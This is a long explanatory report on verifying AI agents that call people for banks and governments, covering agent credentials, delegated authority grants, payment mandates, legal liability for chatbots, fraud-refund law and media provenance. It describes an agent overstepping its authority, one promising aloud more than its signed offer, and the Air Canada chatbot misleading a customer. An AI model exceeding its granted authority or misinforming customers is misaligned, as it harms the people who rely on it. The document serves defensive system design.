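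In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a criminal's agent creates several sub-agents through different AI companies and tells them to make scam calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with the call. After victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and from there to the criminal. Chan and colleagues say the police might find him anyway by tracing internet addresses, so IDs would mainly save time. A criminal could also run his own agents without IDs. They suggest that a telephone service could refuse to connect such agents, but the service would first have to recognise that the caller was an agent.

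The same paper recommends only limited experiments, focused on uses with large effects, such as big financial transactions or contacting people. A bank's fraud calls would fit both examples.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places IDs in a wider system. One part is identity binding, which means confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. An internet phone call, for example, could carry the identity of whoever controls the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there was good reason, much as the authorities can look up a car's owner from a number plate that does not show the name to everyone. This protects private individuals who use agents, but a bank calling its customers has no need for secrecy and should show its name.

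The other part is certification, in which an auditor or another party signs claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it. These claims are harder to verify than a company's name. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates could create false confidence if nobody can reliably test the certified properties. They also note that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, so the first bank to adopt them would gain little until phones could read them.

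### A call about a suspicious payment

Nobody seems to have combined all these layers for calls to the public, but existing parts are enough to show how it could work. Suppose Northfield has hired Parley, an imaginary company, to run its card-fraud agent. A £640 payment from a customer's account looks suspicious, so at 14:02 the agent rings the customer through Acme Telecom.

| Signed statement | Who signs it |
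|---|---|
| This public key belongs to Northfield Bank plc, which has this legal identifier | The issuer of the bank's entity credential |
| This second public key belongs to our card-fraud agent, which Parley operates; valid until 15:00 today | Northfield |
| The program now running is version 4 of the agent | Parley's workload identity server |
| The caller has the right to this phone number, level A | Acme Telecom |
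| Call 88213, from this number to this customer, at 14:02, with the phone's random challenge | The agent |

The phone network has room for Acme's token but not for the other statements, which would travel over the internet, perhaps through the bank's app or a checking service built into the phone. The customer's phone would then do the following:

1. It checks the entity credential against its list of trusted issuers, and makes sure that the credential has neither expired nor been revoked.
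2. It takes Northfield's public key from that credential and uses it to check the agent's credential.
3. It sends the agent a random number, called a challenge, and the agent signs it together with the details of the call.
4. It checks this signature with the agent's public key, and compares the signed details with the call it is actually receiving.

The phone does not check the statement about version 4, because it would not normally recognise Parley's server. Northfield checks it instead, and renews the agent's credential only while the approved version is running. The customer relies on Northfield for this, as she relies on it to know who works in its call centre.

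The challenge stops a stranger from copying the credentials. Suppose the agent has the keys from the toy version of RSA. If the phone sends the number 9, the correct signature is 15, which the phone can check with the public key. On the next call the phone sends 4, and the correct signature is 16. An impostor who had recorded 15 from the first call and sent it again would fail.

The customer's phone could now display "Northfield Bank plc, automated card-fraud agent". If a signature is wrong, the phone should reject the call or warn her. If the credentials are missing, it can show only that the caller's identity is unknown, because most honest callers will not have them for years. Even if every check passes, what the agent tells her could still be wrong, because it may have misread the payment.

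### When the customer's own assistant answers

An AI assistant that answers calls for the customer could run the same checks before she hears anything. It would then be a machine relying party, meaning software that decides for itself whether to trust a claimed identity. It could also look for the £640 payment in her account and refuse to give out one-time codes whatever the caller said.

Developers can program an AI assistant to stop whenever a credential is missing, whereas people in the browser and banking experiments rarely reacted when a security sign disappeared. Chan and colleagues (2024) compare such assistants to browsers, which already reject websites with invalid certificates, but they say it is unclear what information would justify rejecting an AI system. An assistant that turned away every agent without an ID might reject the hospital's agent as well as the impostor's.

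Before it discusses the £640, the bank, Northfield, also needs to know that the customer authorised this assistant to speak for her. Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices, told NIST that a company must ask whether it is dealing with a machine, whether it is dealing with a fraudster, and whether its real customer authorised the assistant. Pindrop wants NIST to pay more attention to whether a real person gave the permission. This concern is reasonable, because if Northfield lets customers authorise an assistant by phone, someone with a clone of the customer's voice might be able to authorise an assistant she didn't choose.

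A customer with an old landline and no assistant cannot check the signatures. The agent can give her a call number, such as 88213, but an impostor can make one up. Her best option is to hang up, dial the phone number on her bank card and give the call number to whoever answers. Northfield's records should show whether its agent made that call and why. The bank therefore still needs a staffed phone line, though fewer people would need it if other customers' devices checked the signatures.

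### One register or many issuers

Someone has to decide which organisations get credentials, and each phone has to be set up to accept decisions from particular issuers. A country could run one central register, as Singapore does for text-message senders. Every applicant would then face the same vetting, no two organisations could hold the same name, and phones could check in one place whether a credential was still valid.

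A central register also concentrates power and risk. A mistake in the register could cut off a bank's calls to all its customers, and an outage could leave every phone unable to check a new caller. If phones consulted the register during each call, its operator could learn who was hearing from a debt collector or a cancer clinic. The operator of a national register would have to reach agreements with foreign operators before the register could help a customer whose bank was abroad.

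With many independent issuers, a bank could get a credential from its regulator, a charity from the charities register and a small shop from a commercial company. SpruceID favours formats that do not depend on one central registry, including verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers. A phone can check such a credential's signature without telling the issuer about the call, although it may still need to download a list of revoked credentials. Competition between issuers should keep prices down for small organisations.

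The main drawback of accepting many issuers is that an impostor needs to fool only one. Suppose a phone accepts credentials from n issuers for any organisation, and each has a probability p of wrongly approving an impostor who applies to all of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves him is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 1% with one issuer and about 39% with 50. Real decisions would not be fully independent, because an issuer might hear about applicants that others had rejected, but more issuers would still give him more attempts.

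Issuers may also have poor incentives. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with the company's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from the certificate and evidently had little trouble getting it.

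Some designs combine the two approaches. GLEIF oversees the vLEI system but lets approved issuers do the vetting, and American call signing has one governance authority and 11 certification authorities. An organisation can also announce in advance which issuers it uses, so that phones reject a credential from any other. If Northfield named two, the impostor's chance of success in the example would fall from 39% to about 2%, provided he could not change the announcement. Web certificates already work partly this way, and their issuers record new certificates in public logs, where a company can look for any it did not request.

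The most natural way to limit who can appear as a bank is to require a banking licence. Regulators already keep lists of the banks they supervise, so a phone could display the word "bank" only if a regulator had signed the credential or confirmed the name. An impostor who founded Northfield Banking Services might still get an entity credential, because his company would exist, but without a licence his agent could not appear on the customer's screen as a bank.

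## What the agent is allowed to say and do, and who answers for it

Suppose the customer's phone has checked the credentials of Northfield's card-fraud agent and shows the bank's name. The agent says the £640 payment was fraudulent and promises to refund it, then asks her for a £25 fee to replace her card. The credentials prove that the bank appointed the agent, but it may still offer or demand something the bank never approved, as a new employee might.

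So the customer also needs to know what the agent is allowed to do. Northfield can tell her through delegation, a recorded grant of limited authority from an organisation to a person or agent.

### A grant for the card-fraud agent

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Granted by | Northfield Bank plc |
| Granted to | Card-fraud agent, operated by Parley, with this public key |
| May | Describe a suspicious payment, block a card, refund a disputed payment |
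| Refund limits | £500 for each payment, £200,000 a day in total |
| May not | Ask for passwords or codes, ask for a payment, ask a customer to move money |
| May pass on | Refunds only, to one other agent |
| Valid | Today, 14:00 to 15:00 |
| Check for revocation at | An address on northfield.example |

The bank and the customer's phone could use the grant like this:

1. A manager approves the grant, and the bank signs it.
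2. When the agent offers the refund, it sends the phone the grant and a signed offer that states the exact act, "refund £640 to this card".
3. The phone checks both signatures, the expiry time and whether the bank has revoked the grant. It then compares the offer with the agent's powers.
4. The phone and the bank each keep a copy of the grant, the offer and the result.

The £640 refund is over the limit, so the phone should tell the customer that a member of staff still has to approve it. The grant rules out the £25 fee altogether, so the phone should warn her not to pay. It would give the same warning if somebody had misled a genuine agent into asking for the fee.

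A phone can easily compare a signed offer with a grant, but checking what the agent says aloud is much harder. The agent could send a permitted offer and promise something else in conversation. The customer's own AI assistant could listen for such promises, though it would sometimes misunderstand.

The phone cannot enforce the daily total either, because it handles only one refund. An agent that rang 10,000 customers and refunded £500 to each would give away £5 million without exceeding the limit for a single payment. Northfield's refund system has to track the total and refuse further refunds once it reaches £200,000.

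The records matter if the bank later denies making the offer. A common way to protect a log is to include in each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to alter all the later ones, and the customer's copy of a single fingerprint can expose the change. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their actions and their intentions in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie each action to a person's approval. Fingerprints help with the log of actions, but a log of intentions would contain only the agent's own account of them.

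### Putting the grant into a token

OAuth, the standard that lets a program use an account without the owner's password, already has a place for most of these fields. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Once the traveller agrees, the calendar service receives a token, a temporary pass that can state what kind of access it allows, which service should accept it and when it expires.

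Two extensions bring OAuth closer to Northfield's grant. Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, lets an authorization request include details such as an amount and a payee, so a token can allow "refunds up to £500" rather than just "refunds". Token Exchange, published in 2020, lets a token identify both the party whose authority it carries and the party using it. Northfield's refund system can then record that the card-fraud agent acted for the bank.

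South and colleagues propose three linked tokens for AI agents:

- A user's ID token identifies the person who is delegating.
- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.

In this design, an individual user delegates a task to an agent, such as booking a holiday. If the agent acted for Northfield, the first token would have to identify the bank. Northfield would also need to show that whoever signed the grant had the authority to do so, perhaps with the kind of role credential that the vLEI system provides.

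South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise to enforce on its own. For example, "refund small payments" might mean payments up to £20 or up to £500. They suggest that a language model turn such instructions into strict rules, which a person then reviews. They would focus on limiting the data and tools an agent can use, because these are easier to list than every task it might attempt.

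Restricting an agent's access works well for controlling its actions inside the bank. If the card-fraud agent has no access to the transfer system, it cannot move a customer's savings, even if someone tricks it. But it could still persuade the customer to move the money herself. An agent that speaks for an institution also needs limits on what it says, which are much harder to write as strict rules.

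The bank could require an employee to approve anything unusual. But South and colleagues warn that too many requests cause "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them properly.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, notes that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Companies that use OAuth unchanged tend to fall back on the shared credentials and long-lived, overly broad keys that NIST warns against.

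### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the card-fraud agent passes the refund to a second agent with a limit of £300. The second agent asks a third, at a payment company, to make the refund and gives it a limit of £400. The payment company's computer receives a correctly signed grant for £400, but the second agent could authorise only £300. To find the true limit, the computer has to check every grant in the chain and use the lowest limit. The check would also show that Northfield had allowed the work to pass to only one other agent.

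A proposed extension, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would require this check of the whole chain and prevent agents from passing on more authority than they hold. It also recommends time limits and lets organisations cap the number of steps in the chain.

According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard traces authority through several agents to the original person in a way that every service can verify. Token Exchange can list the earlier agents in a chain, but its rules forbid services from using those entries to decide whether to allow access.

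Revocation also has to reach everyone in the chain. If Northfield withdraws the first grant at 14:20 and the payment company does not hear about it, the third agent could keep making refunds until the grant expires at 15:00.

Agents in different organisations may also understand the same instruction differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with an exact description of what it believes it is allowed to do. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent answers that it has read-only access to two columns of a particular dataset, and the user or the first agent approves this before work begins. For Northfield, the reply might specify whether "refund" includes the overdraft charges that the theft of the £640 caused.

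### Payment mandates

The most developed public examples of signed grants come from online shopping, where an agent usually spends the customer's money.

In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 other companies, including Mastercard and American Express. The protocol uses signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, the shop signs a basket listing the goods and the price, and she signs her approval of that exact basket. If she will be away, she signs her conditions in advance, such as "two tickets, no more than £150", and the agent may buy only what meets them. The card network and the bank receive a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved.

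| Scheme | Introduced | What it gives the agent or the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | April 2025 | A card token tied to a particular agent and the customer's permission |
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | September 2025 | Mandates that the customer signs |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | September 2025 | A payment token limited to one shop and an amount |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | October 2025 | Signed web requests that help a shop recognise an approved agent |
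| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard, with Google) | 2026 | A signed record of what the customer authorised |

In all of these schemes, the customer grants the authority and the shop checks it, whereas an institutional agent gets its authority from the bank, and the customer is the one who checks. A mandate would suit Northfield's refund quite well, because the bank would be promising its own money and its signature would commit it to a particular amount.

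A demand for payment is different because the money belongs to the customer. Northfield's signature can show that the bank requested £25, but it cannot authorise taking the money from her. She would have to sign a mandate herself. Her phone could compare that mandate with the bank's signed request and refuse to pay if the amount or receiving account differed. The same check would stop an impostor who copied a genuine tax bill and changed the account number, provided the phone required every tax bill to carry a signature.

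Mandates also cover only purchases and payments. Much of what a bank's agent tells people concerns deadlines, eligibility and the bank's rules, and a mistake about these can be expensive too.

### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

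In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything there. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

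The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to be accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a binding contract. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence against a negligence claim. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case does not show how a tribunal would treat a modern language model that had passed thorough tests.

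Lawyers largely agree about the result but caution against reading too much into it. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem superficially. A commentary on Barry Sookman's legal website, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. No higher court seems to have decided quite the same question.

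Other rulings and guidance also make it hard for organisations to disown their software:

- The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a 2023 report that banks could break the law if a chatbot gave inaccurate information or failed to recognise that a customer was using a legal right.
- The United Nations' model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024 as a template for national laws, generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. It includes an optional exception for an action that this person could not have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that.
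- In *Mobley v. Workday*, also in 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed against the supplier of software that screened job applicants. It accepted that the supplier might be liable as the employers' agent, so a company like Parley may sometimes have to answer alongside its client.

A machine-readable grant could complicate these cases. South and colleagues discuss "apparent authority", the doctrine that an agent's actions can bind its organisation if an outsider reasonably believes the agent has permission. They argue that a verifiable grant would reduce the need to rely on appearances. But Northfield might use the grant against its customer. When she asked for the £640 that the agent promised aloud, the bank could answer that her phone had received the £500 limit. If she never saw the limit, this would be rather like expecting Moffatt to find the correct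 rule on another page. A fairer design would show her the limit on her phone before she relies on the promise.

### When a government's agent speaks

A government agency may have less freedom than a company to honour its agent's mistakes. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an out-of-date rule, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because the government may not pay out money that Congress has not authorised. The result would presumably be the same if a chatbot had given the wrong answer, whereas a private company might have to compensate its customer.

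A country's law determines whether software can make an official decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel his interest charges if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the interest. A majority of the Federal Court agreed, holding that a decision required someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and that the officer who produced the letter had not done so. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to automated decisions.

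Legislation can remove this difficulty. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. German law allows fully automated administrative decisions where a statute permits them, but not where an official would have to exercise discretion. An agent's grant should therefore state whether the agent may decide a case or only explain someone else's decision.

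The law can specify how formal notice is sent. US tax law, for example, provides for sending a notice of deficiency by certified or registered post. This notice tells a taxpayer that he owes more tax and starts the time limit for a challenge. An agent could phone to explain the notice, but the call would not replace the letter. The letter also protects people from impostors, because a caller who says that a legal deadline is about to expire should be able to point to a document that arrived earlier.

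### Who pays when the speaker was an impostor

The Air Canada decision is little help when an impostor claiming to be from a bank's fraud team persuades a customer to move her savings, because the bank did not appoint the impostor to speak for it. Whether the customer gets her money back depends mainly on payment law, which treats unauthorised and authorised payments differently.

A payment is unauthorised if a thief makes it. A Polish bank customer typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website, and a thief used them to transfer about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in October that the bank must refund her first, by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud (explained in the court's *Payment services*, 2026). The bank may then try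 to recover the money from her, but it has to prove gross negligence.

A payment is authorised if the customer makes it herself, even if an impostor has deceived her about the reason. Customers have traditionally borne the losses from such payments. Britain changed its rules in October 2024, and the European Union is about to change its own. The table gives the British rules as introduced and the EU rules from the agreed text published by the Council of the EU (2026).

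| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In force since 7 October 2024 | Awaiting Parliament's final vote |
| Impostors covered | Anyone, including false police officers | Only those posing as the customer's own bank or payment company |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 | The full amount |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving banks, half each | The customer's bank |
| Usual time limit | 5 business days | 15 business days after the bank receives notice and a police report |
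| Main exceptions | Fraud, or gross negligence by a customer who is not vulnerable | Fraud or gross negligence |

British banks may also deduct up to £100 from a claim. The rules apply to transfers between British accounts, so they don't cover money that a customer sends directly abroad.

The EU's member governments adopted the regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the final vote is due on 14 December. The refund rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably in late 2028.

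The European rule would not cover many of the frauds that authentication schemes try to stop. Parliament wanted to include impersonation of other bodies, such as the police or tax authorities, but the negotiators dropped the proposal, according to a summary by the company Binar. Only consumers would have the right to a refund, so Fideuram could not have used it to recover its €95 million.

Even a call from someone posing as the bank may not qualify, because the impostor must have been "using communication channels attributed to" the customer's bank. A call that displays Northfield's number clearly fits. If the impostor rents her own number and merely says that she works for Northfield, the bank might argue that the number was never attributed to it. Courts may well read the phrase more generously, but whether the impostor spoofed a number or rented one could decide whether the victim gets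 the money back.

### Whether liability makes institutions prove who they are

Supporters of refunds argue that banks will do more to authenticate themselves if impersonation costs them money. In an invented example, impostors take £2 million a year from Northfield's customers, and a £300,000 call-status screen would prevent £500,000 of that.

| Who bears the losses | Northfield's yearly saving | After paying for the screen |
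|---|---|---|
| Customers | £0 | −£300,000 |
| Northfield and the receiving banks, half each | £250,000 | −£50,000 |
| Northfield | £500,000 | +£200,000 |

The screen is worth more than it costs in every row, but Northfield profits from it only when Northfield bears the whole loss. Britain's equal split of the loss weakens Northfield's incentive to authenticate its calls, but it gives receiving banks a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect the money, which Northfield cannot do for them.

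Customers still bear most fraud losses in some places. In Ireland, payment users bore about three-quarters of the losses from payment fraud of all kinds in 2025 (€84 million of €112.7 million), according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

Critics reply that people who expect a refund will take less care, which is plausible but has little support in the early British figures. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported 8% fewer cases of authorised payment fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although losses rose by 12%. Many other things changed over that period, so the figures cannot show whether refunds make people less careful. Victims also cannot be sure of a refund, because the bank may allege gross negligence. Many did try to check the caller's story before they paid.

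The stronger objection is that refunds make banks pay for other companies' failures. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) complains that banks often have to compensate victims of fraud that began elsewhere, and calls for clear responsibility across the digital industry. Northfield cannot replace another company's old phone equipment or remove a false advertisement from Facebook. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reported that the European Commission accused Meta on 3 December of failing to protect users from scam advertisements.

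The new EU regulation partly meets this objection. Phone and email companies must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation, including false caller numbers, but the article that creates this duty does not make them refund anyone. Online platforms face stricter liability if they leave fraudulent content up after a warning, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. A bank that refunds a customer may therefore find it harder to recover the money if the fraud began with a spoofed call than if it began with an advertisement the platform had been warned about.

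Since December 2024, Singapore has made phone companies share the cost of phishing losses. If a bank fails in one of its listed duties, it compensates the victim. If the bank complies but the phone company does not, for example because it delivers a text it should have blocked, the phone company pays. This rewards each company for doing its part, but the customer bears the loss if both comply. The scheme covers only phishing that leads to unauthorised payments, so it would not help someone whom a caller persuaded to transfer the money herself.

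## Marking where speech, images and documents came from

During a call with Northfield's agent, a customer can have her phone send the agent a random challenge, or she can hang up and ring the bank. Neither check works when her cousin forwards her a video of a finance minister. Somebody made the video days or years ago, and other people may have cut, copied and compressed it since. Proof of its origin has to accompany the file or be in a separate record that the viewer can find, and it has to remain verifiable after the ministry has replaced its keys.

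Genuine old recordings can also mislead. If someone recirculates a 2023 video in which the ministry extended a tax deadline, its signature may still be valid, and a viewer who doesn't notice the video's date may pay late.

### How Content Credentials work

Provenance is a checkable record of who made a recording, image or document and how people changed it afterwards. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Suppose an imaginary finance ministry signs a two-minute video about tax refunds. Its software does the following:

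1. It calculates a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash leaves out the space reserved for the record itself.
2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, which include the hash, the date and any use of AI.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with the ministry's secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and attaches this to the file.

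A broadcaster then cuts a 20-second clip, which has a different hash, so the ministry's manifest does not match it. The broadcaster's editing program makes a second manifest with the clip's hash and a note of the cut, signs it with the broadcaster's key, and keeps the ministry's manifest as a record of the source. C2PA recommends making a new manifest at significant moments, such as creation or export, rather than after every small change.

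A viewer's app checks the latest signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted signers. It checks the time-stamp and the assertions, and may check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one. If the original video passes every check, the ministry's key signed it and nobody has altered the protected data since. For the clip, the viewer depends on the broadcaster's account of the cut, because the app does not have the full video to compare it with.

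C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity of the signer, but the certificate often names the company behind a camera or an AI service. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a reporter made a test video with OpenAI's Sora, and it carried the words "Issued by OpenAI". If only the camera signed the ministry's video, viewers could learn which model filmed it but not whether the ministry did, because an impostor can buy the same camera. Even the ministry's own signature does not prove that the minister's figures are right.

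### An independent review

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the security of recent versions of C2PA and advised against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found that someone could replace a file's time-stamp undetected, and that the format lets a signer leave some data, such as a photo's location, unprotected.

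Revocation is the most serious problem for an institution, because C2PA makes the check for revoked certificates optional. After a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still showed the signature as valid, another company's tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. If a thief stole the ministry's key, some viewers' apps might keep accepting videos he signed with it even after the ministry had reported the theft.

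Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for longer than that, 22 months. Under C2PA's specification, trusted time-stamps should keep old signatures checkable indefinitely, but that did not happen with this image.

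Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, is more optimistic. Its own study, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), says that a valid manifest can give high confidence when the signer works in a secure data centre, assuming that someone keeps the list of trusted signers up to date.

### What a watermark can add

A watermark is a pattern of small changes to a picture or sound that people barely notice but software can detect. AI companies add watermarks to generated images and audio. The pattern can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the file's manifest, which can help people recover the manifest if somebody has removed it from the file.

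Detection is probabilistic. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and searches for similar files. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those included an exact hash match. A watermark alone could not show that the file was identical to the one the signer issued.

If a detector finds an AI company's watermark, the company's tool probably generated or edited at least part of the file, but the organisation itself may have used the tool. The finance ministry might use AI to dub its minister into another language, and the result would carry the mark even though the minister had approved every word. People can also use the mark to discredit real material. Young and colleagues describe a case in which someone uses AI to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, and a crude checker then labels the whole photograph as AI.

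The absence of a watermark is even less informative. Criminals can use open models that never add one, and researchers have removed good watermarks from images and audio with little loss of quality. Large AI companies introduced watermarks for text in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). But these work poorly on short passages, such as a two-line message about an unpaid toll, and paraphrasing can defeat them.

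The public often has no way to look for the marks. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an August 2026 test by Indicator with the human rights group WITNESS, found that seven of 13 AI companies appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

### What "unsigned" means

A valid signature from the ministry is good evidence that the ministry issued a video. A missing signature is stronger evidence of a fake when more of the ministry's genuine videos are signed. In this invented example, 900 genuine videos and 100 fakes circulate in the ministry's name in a month. Nobody has stolen the ministry's key, so none of the fakes has its signature.

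| Genuine videos that reach viewers signed | Unsigned genuine videos | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned video is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

An unsigned video becomes only slightly more suspicious when the ministry goes from signing nothing to having half its videos reach viewers signed. Nearly all of the increase comes near the end of the table. Even in the last row, one unsigned video in 12 is genuine, perhaps filmed by an official on an old phone during a flood.

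The first column counts the signatures that reach viewers, not those the ministry makes. If the ministry signs everything but websites and apps remove four out of five signatures, the 20% row applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating missing records as suspicious would require people to attach records to all content, real and synthetic. Young and colleagues worry about the effect on people who film human rights abuses without the right equipment. A single institution could set a narrower rule by promising to sign all its own videos. Domain owners already do something similar for email with DMARC, but an email names the domain whose policy applies. A video may show only a minister's face, so an app would first have to work out which ministry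 it supposedly came from.

### Whether the record reaches the viewer

In October 2025, The Washington Post posted a video made with Sora to eight social platforms. All eight removed the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Platforms can label AI material even if they then discard the record of its origin. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, has audited how often they label it. In its October 2025 audit, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. A smaller audit in March 2026, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

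The results depended heavily on which company had made the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta, which marks them differently. None of these tests used a video that a government or bank had signed, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to the ministry's video.

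From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible and to let users inspect it. The EU's rules do not bind platforms that only pass on other people's content, but the European Commission (2026) "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marks.

### Official videos, documents and letters

Few governments or banks seem to sign the videos and images they publish. Arizona's pilot is one of the few examples, and some proposed laws would make state agencies add provenance information to all their media. No bank appears to have promised to sign everything it releases.

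Signed documents have a longer history. The US Government Publishing Office signs PDF copies of official publications, and since 2013 the signed electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal has been the legally authentic one. PDFs suit signatures better than videos do because people usually forward PDFs unchanged, while social platforms compress videos on upload.

A PDF loses its digital signature when printed, but a printed letter can carry a signed barcode. French tax notices have one, called 2D-Doc, containing the notice's main details. The reader has to compare those details with the printed text, since a forger can copy a real barcode onto a false letter.

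### Detecting synthetic speech

A victim of the Osceola County fraud had only a voicemail, with no signature to check. Software can look for traces of synthetic speech instead, but it has difficulty with phone calls because networks discard much of the sound and compress the rest, which can remove those traces.

Researchers usually test deepfake detectors on uncompressed audio. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested them on compressed audio and found that they made more errors at lower bitrates. With two of the compression methods, detectors mainly became worse at recognising genuine speech, so on a poor connection the software might label a real official's voice as fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also found a sharp decline in performance, even in detectors that worked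 well under other kinds of distortion. Both papers concentrate on newer, AI-based compression, which ordinary phone calls do not generally use, so the size of the decline may be different on those calls.

Podonos, which runs a public benchmark, has created a more direct test by putting 4,524 clips of real and fake speech through the kinds of compression used on landlines, mobile networks and internet calls. As of November 2026 it had published no scores for these versions, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's detector. Good scores on clean audio are weak evidence of how well a detector will handle a phone call in an accent, or from a voice generator, that is new to it.

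Even a perfect detector would show only whether a speaker is an AI, but the customer needs to know whether the speaker represents Northfield. It would flag Northfield's own AI agent and pass the woman from the "fraud team" because she is human.

### Duties to say that a speaker is an AI

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's consent, and must say at the start who is responsible for the call. The ruling does not require them to disclose that the voice is AI-generated, but the FCC proposed a separate rule that August that would.

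The ruling followed calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire voters from voting in a primary election. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under the ban on deceptive spoofing, which applies whatever voice a caller uses. The phone company that had signed the calls with level A agreed to pay $1 million.

The European Union does require disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act has several parts:

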